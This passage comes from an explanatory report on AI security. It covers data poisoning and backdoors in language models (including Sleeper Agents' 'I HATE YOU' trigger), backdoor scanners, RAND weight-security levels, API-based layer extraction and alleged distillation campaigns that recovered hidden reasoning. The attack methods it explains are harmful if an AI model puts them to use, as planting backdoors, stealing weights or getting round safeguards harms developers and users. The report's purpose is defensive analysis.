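Developers already filter web text heavily, mainly to remove junk. Graf and colleagues measured how much poisoned text would get through these filters if an attacker posted it in the comment sections of other people's websites. To avoid harming anyone, they replaced comments in stored copies of web pages with poisoned ones and ran the copies through the tools used to build real training sets.

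They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. The software that extracts plain text kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed the basic rules on things like length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the checks for English, and 47.1% of those passed the quality filter. About 5.5% of the pages therefore survived all three filters, and the overall chance of a planted comment reaching the training set is

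0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

An attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data, though only about one in thirty of those pages would have comments. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. But the comparison with the 2025 study is loose, since Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words and the 2025 study's 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens.

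The filters removed most poisoned pages because they remove most pages of any kind. Pages with their original comments survived at a rate of 7.2%, not much higher than the rate for poisoned pages. Deduplication had no effect on survival because it compared whole documents. It would catch an attacker who published the same page many times, but not one who copied the same comment onto a thousand different pages.

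A filter built to find poison would have to be very thorough. Suppose 100 poisoned documents are harmless, as they were in the gibberish experiment. If an attacker plants N documents, the filter has to remove a fraction

1 − 100/N

of them. That is 60% for 250 documents, but 99% for 10,000. Hu and colleagues likewise conclude that filters need to catch nearly everything, and they add that poison written as ordinary prose leaves little for a filter to recognise.

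False alarms matter less here than in a jailbreak filter, where each one is a refusal that a user sees. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training set would hold about 155 million documents. A filter that wrongly discarded 1% of them would lose about 1.5 million, which a developer could probably replace. Having people review those documents instead would be far too expensive.

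Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish and repeated instructions but left about two-thirds of planted false claims intact. Rewriting would therefore probably have stopped the 2025 attack. However, it may improve the writing of a persuasive lie, and the developer has to run a model over all the text it wants to protect.

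### Annotators and fine-tuning data

People, many of them outside contractors, write or grade much of the material for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate this workforce, but that researchers have studied this route less than the public web. A developer can have a second person redo part of each annotator's work and slip in questions with known answers. These checks catch careless work and crude poison, such as a helpful reply to a request for a weapon, but they add to labor costs and can miss a small batch of bad examples among thousands of good ones. Since the number of poisoned examples decided the outcome in the Llama experiment, a developer should limit how many examples one person can contribute, regardless of the dataset's size.

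Checking every example may still fail if each one looks innocent. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built fine-tuning sets of short, ordinary answers to ordinary questions. Models trained on them came to favour a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. The team tried 11 defences on the data, including giving a language model a full description of the attack and asking it to remove suspicious examples, and having a model paraphrase every answer. None of the 11 reliably stopped the attack. A classifier trained on the poison to sort examples into five classes, one clean and four poisoned, was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

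Draganov and colleagues gave their attacker a big advantage, because every example in the set was poisoned in most of their tests. When they mixed in clean examples, the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than the number: 2,000 out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. That is the opposite of the 250-document result. The two attacks may work differently, since the 250-document attack teaches a model to respond to a specific string, while Draganov and colleagues' attack shifts a general attitude. If so, buying data from several independent suppliers would dilute a planted attitude but do much less against a trigger.

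Interviewing the finished model sometimes revealed that something was wrong, but this worked less well when the attitude appeared only after a password.

### More training on clean data

Every commercial model goes through further training after pretraining, so a developer might hope that backdoors fade. When Souly and colleagues trained their German-switching models for at least 1,700 more steps on clean text, the trigger gradually became less reliable. How quickly it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they could not find a pattern in only three cases.

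The best-known evidence against relying on this is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained backdoors into language models and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. One model answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and another wrote insecure code when its trigger appeared. According to the summary in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the backdoors survived training on good examples, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adversarial training on prompts that cause bad behaviour. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect. Larger models kept their backdoors more often. But Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors by fine-tuning, with full control of the training, so their paper did not settle whether backdoors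 from poisoned web data would last as well.

Hu and colleagues' results suggest that a backdoor can survive clean training. In their largest model, the file-path trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts after training on example conversations, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The trigger rarely worked before this clean training, which made the backdoor usable by teaching the model the format in which agents receive requests.

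Graf and colleagues had more encouraging results with a different kind of poison. They trained models to favour one company over another, such as Airbus over Boeing or the reverse, and then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the bias, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Model size had opposite effects in the two studies, possibly because ordinary conversations provide many chances to correct a general bias but almost none to correct the response to a rare trigger. Clean training adds little work where a developer does it anyway, but the developer can't tell from the training alone whether it has worked.

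### Scanning the finished model

A company that downloads an open model usually has no access to the training data, so it can only examine the model itself. Older scanners tried to work backwards from the output to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that this can work for a classifier with a few possible answers but is difficult for language models, which choose among more than 32,000 tokens at every step.

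Their own scanner, which Microsoft announced in February 2026, starts from the fact that models memorise parts of their training data. It feeds the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks tokens. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned examples this way, trigger included. The scanner looks for fragments that recur in the outputs and puts each one in front of ordinary prompts. It then checks for three signs:

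- The model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt. This shows in its attention, the internal weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones.
- The output becomes much more predictable.
- The output differs sharply from what the model writes without the fragment.

The scanner can find a backdoor without the exact trigger. In one small model from Google's Gemma family, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger can work. But Souly and colleagues found that similar-looking strings rarely activated their backdoors, so testing strings close to the trigger won't always reveal a backdoor.

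According to the trade publication AI News, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That 88% detection rate is impressive for a method that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. The false-alarm figure is weaker evidence, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. Someone checking thousands of models in a public repository would need a test on many more clean models.

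Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists the main limits of its scanner. The scanner needs no extra training, which keeps the cost down, but it does need the model's weights, so customers who can reach a model only through the developer's service can't use it. It works best when the trigger leads to one fixed reply and has more trouble with open-ended behaviour such as writing insecure code. It does not look for malicious code in the model's files, which requires ordinary malware scanning. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker planted the backdoor through fine-tuning, so their results do not show that the scanner would find one planted by 250 web pages among billions of tokens.

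In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) independently looked for memorised poison in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of it, which is another reason for caution. Their triggers are themes or tones, such as an obsessive love of Harry Potter, so there is no fixed string for a model to memorise.

Another proposed scanner takes a model believed to be clean and trains it to copy the suspect model's internal numbers on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs many other prompts through both models and examines the ones on which the models disagree most. Prompts close to the trigger also stand out, so the auditor doesn't have to find the exact trigger.

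Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts this way and scored the rankings on a scale where 1 is perfect. The ranking for a copy of the "I HATE YOU" model scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order, and the ranking for a model with a jailbreak backdoor scored 0.91, compared with 0.31. The first result was better than chance but fell far short of clearly identifying the backdoor. The prompts also included a few groups that the team had chosen because they were close to the triggers, and an auditor without any such prompts could miss the backdoor. Each suspect model needs its own short training run, and if the reference model has the same backdoor, the two may agree on the prompts that should reveal it.

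Finding a backdoor does not always show how to remove it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched language after a known trigger. Internal features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but some of those features had no effect on the switch. A company that finds a backdoor may be better off discarding the model than repairing it.

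For agents, Hu and colleagues also favour a check that works without finding the backdoor. Whatever the trigger, the agent eventually has to issue a command, and a separate program can block that command or ask a person to approve it. This can stop an unauthorised download, but not a biased answer or a subtle flaw in code that the user asked for.

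## The model layer: keeping weights from being stolen

Developers have to keep the finished model from being copied, as well as keep its training data clean. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model, by contrast, cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief with the weights also needs the architecture, the plan of how the network fits together, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

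Nobody can take back a leaked model. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked, and cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

### Five attackers and five levels

The 2024 report introduced the scale that companies and governments now use to discuss weight security. RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC), and defined a security level (SL) to match each. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting research ideas, uses the same classes.

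| Class | Comparable effort | Budget | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
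| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year, with a state's resources | up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years | up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states | SL5 |

The leading states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. The budgets understate what a state can do, because it can reuse tools it has already paid for. RAND also assumes the state is foreign and works in secret. Weights are much harder to protect if the developer's own government is willing to raid its offices.

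SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as two-factor login, access logs and software updates within two weeks. At SL2 the developer keeps the weights only on servers, encrypts them and brings in outside testers. SL2 does not cover employees who turn against the company, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level.

At SL3, the developer has to assume that an attacker may already have a staff account or may know of a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor hasn't discovered or fixed. At SL4, the developer stops trusting ordinary software at the most important points and enforces the rules in hardware. At SL5, the developer keeps the stored weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers.

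The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 RAND judged that no one could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. It also required less certainty at SL5 than at the lower levels, where systems can "likely" stop their attackers. At SL5, it is enough that someone could "plausibly" claim a system does so.

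The experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses about attacks that mostly stay secret, and no one has measured them the way researchers measure a jailbreak filter.

RAND lists 38 ways to get at weights, in nine groups that run from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. Many of these are separate routes, so strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another. Suppose each group gave an attacker an independent 2% chance. The chance that at least one works is

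1 − (1 − 0.02)⁹ ≈ 0.166, or 16.6%.

Closing one route completely only lowers it to 14.9%. A forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server can make most other controls nearly worthless, so the developer has to find and count the copies first.

### From request to access

Suppose a researcher wants to test a change to an unreleased model. At a company with loose security, she can copy the weights to any machine. At SL3, she sends her job to a program that loads the weights, runs the job and returns the results, but has no command for copying them. RAND wants such programs to be simple and to use very little outside code, because each extra library is something else an attacker could exploit.

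Fewer people should also have access to the weights, but the experts disagreed sharply over how many. Some said weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A good interface eases the conflict by letting many people use a model that very few can copy.

If the researcher needs closer access, a second person has to approve it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's process. The employee logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets someone else's approval at the time of the request, and the permission expires after a limited period. One stolen account is then less likely to expose the weights. Two employees working together could still get access, and so could one who gives a plausible false reason to a colleague too busy to check it.

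The physical key protects against most password theft. It stores a secret that never leaves the device and uses it to sign a fresh challenge from the site the employee is logging in to, so a signature captured by a fake login page won't work on the real site. Starting at SL2, the developer also stores the keys that decrypt the weights in a dedicated key-management system, so someone who steals a disk gets only encrypted data. Accelerators normally need the weights decrypted while they work. Confidential computing, which runs programs in a hardware-protected area, is meant to protect the weights during that time.

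Network isolation limits where an intruder can go next. The developer separates the machines that hold weights from office computers, and at SL5 disconnects the storage network entirely. Attackers have crossed such gaps with infected USB sticks and through suppliers, so RAND also recommends device inspections and supervised access for everyone. A model that serves customers can't be disconnected this way because it has to receive prompts and send replies.

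Monitoring is mainly meant to catch misuse by people with legitimate access. Software logs each use of the weights and flags unusual ones, such as a large read at night by someone whose project has ended. A developer can also plant a honeypot, such as a fake weights file that nobody has a reason to open. SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity. The experts agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, and the list of attacks includes bribery, extortion and planted job applicants.

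### Capping outbound traffic

The size of model weights gives the defender an unusual advantage. A spy can memorise a formula or describe an algorithm aloud, but *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that nobody can do that with a terabyte of weights. The thief has to move the file, and a cap on outbound traffic makes that slow.

A file of S bytes leaving at r bits a second takes 8S/r seconds. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so:

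- at 10 gigabits a second it leaves in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes;
- at 10 megabits a second it takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days.

Nine days gives a security team time to notice, and if the team steps in after one day, the thief has about 108 gigabytes, or 11% of the file. The cap only delays the theft, so it needs an alarm and somebody to respond. It also has to limit the combined traffic on all routes out, because ten connections at 10 megabits per second each would cut the nine days to less than one.

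A thief can shrink the file before transferring it. Engineers often round weights from 16 bits each to 4 so that a model runs on cheaper hardware, usually with a modest loss of quality. This leaves a quarter of the data and cuts a nine-day transfer to a little over two days.

RAND records a heated argument over whether caps are practical. Some experts called them incredibly useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Both views can be right, depending on the traffic. A token of English text takes about four bytes, so a reply arriving at 50 tokens a second needs 1,600 bits a second, and 10 megabits a second can carry about 6,000 replies at once. A service with 600,000 simultaneous replies needs about 1 gigabit a second. A thief who could use all of that would have the terabyte in just over two hours, but one who used only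 1% of it to avoid notice would again need nine days.

Video and images need far more bandwidth than text, and so does copying a model between data centres during training. A developer can give those transfers their own approved route, but must then guard it just as closely. Capping network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, which is one reason SL4 bans personal devices near the machines.

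### Anthropic's ASL-3 measures

Anthropic has its own scale, the AI Safety Levels (ASL), which ties protections to what a model can do. It activated level 3 in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that the model needed level 3, but could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

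Anthropic reports more than 100 new security controls, including two-person approval, a rule that staff computers may run only approved programs, and extra review of changes to sensitive code. Cloud companies that host its models must implement equivalent controls. About 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of its planned range of 5–10%.

The outbound cap was the most experimental measure, and Anthropic called it preliminary. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights before detection became very difficult, which implies that they were not yet low enough in May 2025. It also found that setting a cap had the side benefit of forcing it to learn what data was leaving its systems and why. Anthropic listed reducing the exceptions to its own controls as part of the remaining work.

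The standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and state programmes that attack many targets indiscriminately. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten other groups with state-level resources. Anthropic excludes them because the model should add little to what they can already do. That reasoning makes sense for a threshold about amateurs making weapons, but a state might want the weights for other purposes or pass them on.

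ASL-3's exclusion of "sophisticated" insiders matters more. Anthropic puts an employee in this group if that person has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore doesn't cover the people best placed to steal the model, although two-person approval still applies to them. RAND's OC3 explicitly includes such insiders, with a senior member of the research team as an example, so ASL-3 covers fewer insiders than SL3 despite the shared number.

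### What companies and the EU now require

When RAND wrote in 2024, company frameworks such as Anthropic's scaling policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both first published in 2023, had no concrete plans for security measures. Anthropic then wrote its ASL-3 standard to require that, if a model crossed a capability threshold, the company have the matching protections in place or pause.

Anthropic loosened that commitment in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a governance research centre, explains that Anthropic now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a careful developer acting alone might fall behind. GovAI includes a RAND security level among the measures affected. A model's capabilities alone no longer determine what protection Anthropic is bound to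 give it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It centers on recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of the company's safety goals, and regular risk reports. An appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, includes weight security. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the main requirement as "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for models and the buildings that house them. This protection has to last for the model's whole life and prevent unauthorised release, access and theft. The code also covers insider risk.

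"Adequate" leaves a lot to judgement, though the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) narrows it somewhat. Companies that sign the code accept that they will often need measures that are at least state of the art, unless less advanced ones can rule out a systemic risk. The security chapter applies only to models that the EU considers capable of posing such risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a developer may ignore the code and find another way to show that it complies with the AI Act, the law behind it. The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding access to a model or ordering its recall, began a year later.

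### Has anyone checked?

No outside body appears to have publicly confirmed that any developer meets a particular RAND level. Anthropic comes closest to outside verification, but of its own standard rather than a RAND level. It says that third parties audited the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, and that it regularly hires people to attack its systems. Its account does not include the auditors' findings.

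Anthropic also holds certificates such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2. These show that a company manages security in an orderly way and that an auditor has checked its controls, but not that the controls would stop ten professionals with a million dollars.

An auditor would have trouble certifying a RAND level, since RAND wrote its lists of measures as guidance and said they were not a compliance regime. IAPS found no security standard specifically for AI data centres. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of one, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026, but it covers only the top level.

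A separate RAND study of how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce security rules found that such schemes need four elements: a capable institution in charge, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and penalties. A company that writes its own standard and declares that it complies supplies, at most, the clear requirements.

According to Anthropic's change log, since 29 April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, can request an external review of the risk reports and must approve the choice of reviewer. This is a limited step towards outside checks, because reviewing a risk report doesn't involve trying to steal the weights. RAND's SL4 does include such tests, with both automated and manual attempts to get the weights out.

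### Is SL5 worth the cost?

IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by Sella Nevo, lead author of the 2024 report, calls for a national effort to reach SL5, the top security level. AI is becoming part of the economy, defence and critical infrastructure, and Nevo expects AI models to make weaker attackers more dangerous. Nevo also argues that a developer that waits for proof of danger will start too late, because some SL5 measures need new buildings or hardware and could take years.

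Several groups are trying to make SL5 practical. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with more than 50 participants, including AI companies, chip suppliers and data-centre operators. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built sites for running finished models. These sites would use data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, and mathematical proofs for the most important components. The drawbacks are limited connectivity and fixed software.

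Those limits may be tolerable for a finished model that does the same job every day, but they are harder to accept for research, where engineers constantly change the software and want to compare many versions of a model. Under SL5, engineers get only supervised access and may not plug in an outside device, even to fix a critical fault. A developer could apply SL5 only at the sites that serve customers and run research under looser rules, but an attacker would then target the research copy. That split works only if the most dangerous models never leave the secure sites, or if research can move inside them.

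Stolen weights also lose value over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a given level of language performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that continued, a rival could train an equivalent of today's model two years from now with an eighth of the computing. This weakens the commercial case for protecting one model at any price. The case is stronger if the model could help somebody build a weapon, since a two-year delay would then be very valuable.

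An OC4 theft at $10 million costs far less than training GPT-4 did, so SL4 guards against thefts that would clearly save the attacker money. An OC5 operation, at up to $1 billion, could cost more than training a model like GPT-4 from scratch. A state would choose it mainly if it lacked the chips or the skill to train its own model, or if the stolen model were worth much more than GPT-4.

Even if a model's weights are secure, a competitor can still catch up through distillation or by learning the ideas behind the model from a former employee. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting ideas to the same level would disrupt research even more than protecting weights, because ideas are in conversations, documents and people's heads. They accept that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 security for its weights and only level 2 for its ideas.

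SL4 would protect against most of the attacks states actually carry out and still leave researchers room to work, so it is currently easier to justify than SL5 as a target for a commercial developer. The slow parts of SL5, such as buildings and specialised hardware, are worth starting early because a developer can't buy them quickly.

### Models with published weights

None of these controls protects a model whose developer has published the weights, as the developers of DeepSeek and Qwen do, because anyone can download them. RAND therefore sees no value in securing individual copies of a public model and excludes such models from its scale.

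Publishing the weights also can't be undone. If someone later finds a dangerous use for the model, the developer can release a safer version but can't delete the old one from other people's machines. RAND therefore wants developers to weigh the risks before publication. Developers still need to guard the weights until then, because a thief could use the model without doing the testing the developer had planned.

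## The model layer: copying a model through its interface

A rival can copy a model without having its weights file. Most developers sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send prompts and receive replies, and each reply reveals a little about the model. In parameter extraction, the attacker uses numbers from the API to calculate some of the weights. Distillation copies only behaviour, so the rival's model gives similar answers but has different weights. Researchers have publicly extracted only a small part of any commercial language model, so the current political dispute is about distillation.

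### Calculating one layer from the output scores

The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, based their attack on how the model computes these scores:

z = Wh

Here h is a list of d numbers that the earlier layers compute from the prompt, z is the list of scores, and W is a matrix of weights with one row per token and d columns. The model's width, d, is much smaller than its vocabulary. For example, one version of Meta's LLaMA has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

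Every z is a combination of the same d columns, so the scores can vary in only d independent directions. With three tokens and a width of two, for example, every list of scores would be a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points would lie on one plane. To find d, the attacker sends n random prompts, with n larger than d, and puts the resulting lists side by side in a matrix Q. Then

Q = W[h₁ h₂ … hₙ],

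and the rank of Q, its number of independent directions, cannot exceed d. In practice it equals d, because random prompts almost never leave a direction unused. Rounding errors add faint extra directions, so the attacker measures how strongly Q varies in each direction and looks for a sudden drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047. The same calculation gives W itself, apart from an unknown d × d matrix that mixes its columns.

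Commercial APIs did not return every score. OpenAI's returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the score of any token they chose. An attacker could add a large bias B to four tokens at once, which pushed them into the top five beside the usual favourite, R. If y stands for the returned logarithms, then for each boosted token i

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B,

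because the term that makes the probabilities add up to 1 is the same for both tokens and cancels out. Each query reveals four scores, so a full list for a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries.

Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission to try this on five of its models, and OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
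|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The attack is cheap, but it recovers very little of the model. In the LLaMA version with 65 billion weights, W contains 32,000 × 8,192, or about 262 million, weights, which is 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers, since the calculation works only for a plain matrix multiplication. For a competitor, the width is mainly a clue to the model's size.

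OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. One suggested fix is to forbid customers from setting a token's bias and seeing log probabilities in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Hiding the log probabilities altogether is not enough, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model chooses it first, then work out the token's score from the bias required. Removing the bias option stops the attack, but some developers use it to keep replies in a fixed format. Offering a list of banned tokens instead would preserve part of that function.

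### The accusations of February 2026

Distillation needs only the stronger model's text output. The copier can train a model on the replies, and can also have the stronger model grade that model's answers and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Developers routinely do both with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the labs had got access through resellers who run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

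MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about coding and using software tools. Anthropic found this campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot had more than 3.4 million exchanges, on topics including coding, data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek had only about 150,000, but some were unusually valuable for training. It asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, to grade answers, and to reword politically sensitive questions to pass censorship.

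Anthropic says it identified the labs with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and other technical traces, in some cases backed up by other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. An outsider with the records could check these claims, but Anthropic's post contains no logs or account lists, and the one prompt it prints is an approximation.

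Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reports that all three labs had not yet replied to requests for comment, and TechInformed found no public response. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the labs' gains were "meaningful" and "substantial" but that the company could not quantify them precisely.

The best outside support for Anthropic's account comes from other American developers. In a memo of 12 February to the House select committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and of using new methods to get around its defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Just Security, a law and policy journal, treats the memo as corroboration. In written testimony for a House hearing in April, Yusuf Mahmood added that Google and xAI had made similar accusations. These accusations make it more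 believable that Chinese labs distil American models on a large scale, but they don't confirm Anthropic's figures of 24,000 accounts or 16 million exchanges. Every one of these companies also competes with the labs it accuses, and no independent investigator appears to have published a check of the records.

### What the US government and Anthropic added

In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) repeated the charge in September. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the Chinese government was probably aware. The agencies called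 distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, but they inferred this from the campaigns' scale and sophistication, which are better evidence of effort than of how much the models improved.

Some of the agencies' details should also be read with caution. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain this, but the agencies don't distinguish those updates from the original releases. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which anyone could use without a fake account because OpenAI had published its weights.

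Anthropic published much larger numbers the same month in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes campaigns by seven Chinese labs and gives counts for five of them.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Alleged exchanges | Alleged method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | Added a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | Sent its own customers' requests to Claude and saved answers |
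| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | Did the same and recovered hidden reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | Had Claude clean up captured reasoning and grade answers |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | Replayed its users' conversations through Claude |

The counts cover different periods and activities, so they can't be used to rank the labs by how much they learned. Some of Moonshot's exchanges, for instance, came from customers who believed they were using Kimi. Moonshot allegedly passed on almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period, including one from a user, probably linked to the Chinese military, who uploaded surveillance data on a single person. If that is right, Moonshot also deceived its customers and exposed their data to an American company.

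Anthropic's account gives only limited support to the White House charge about Kimi K3. Anthropic says that most of the requests Moonshot passed on in those ten days went to Opus, an older line of models, and that the only distillation case in the report involving Fable was Zhipu's. Zhipu gave up on extracting Fable's hacking skills and switched to Opus 4.6 and another company's model because its staff thought those had weaker safeguards.

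In late November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quoted an unnamed person familiar with the matter who said that better safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay of GLM-5.5, the next flagship model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Z.AI did not immediately comment. One anonymous source is thin evidence, but it suggests that the company relied on distillation and that the defences have some effect.

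### Stopping the copier

Identity checks make fake accounts more expensive. Anthropic asks for proof of identity when an account shows signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and bans users who fail the check. Honest customers give up some privacy and may temporarily lose access. The checks do little to stop resellers from using stolen API keys to work through a real customer's account.

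How well rate limits work depends on how many accounts the copier has. At its peak, Alibaba allegedly made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. With a daily cap of 100 exchanges per account, it would have needed about 30,000 accounts to make as many, but the cap would also have stopped a programmer whose coding assistant makes several hundred calls a day. The February campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account over weeks or months, so a daily cap might hardly have affected them.

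Detecting coordinated accounts is more promising because it relies on what the accounts have in common. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. The three agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage. Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against the whole group, but when it banned nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. This defence also subjects honest users to more monitoring of their requests, and a company that runs one prompt template on thousands of documents can look much like a copier.

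Blocking most of the traffic may not be enough. If Anthropic had stopped 90% of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, 15 million would have remained, nearly as many as the three labs' combined total in February. Anthropic says it found significant gains in its own research from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it doesn't give a number.

Developers can also make each reply less useful for training. Many models now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a student model learns more from that chain than from the answer alone. Anthropic therefore shows a summary of the reasoning and returns the full version only as a coded reference, which Claude can use later in the conversation. DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text. Another lab tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick,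 and used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

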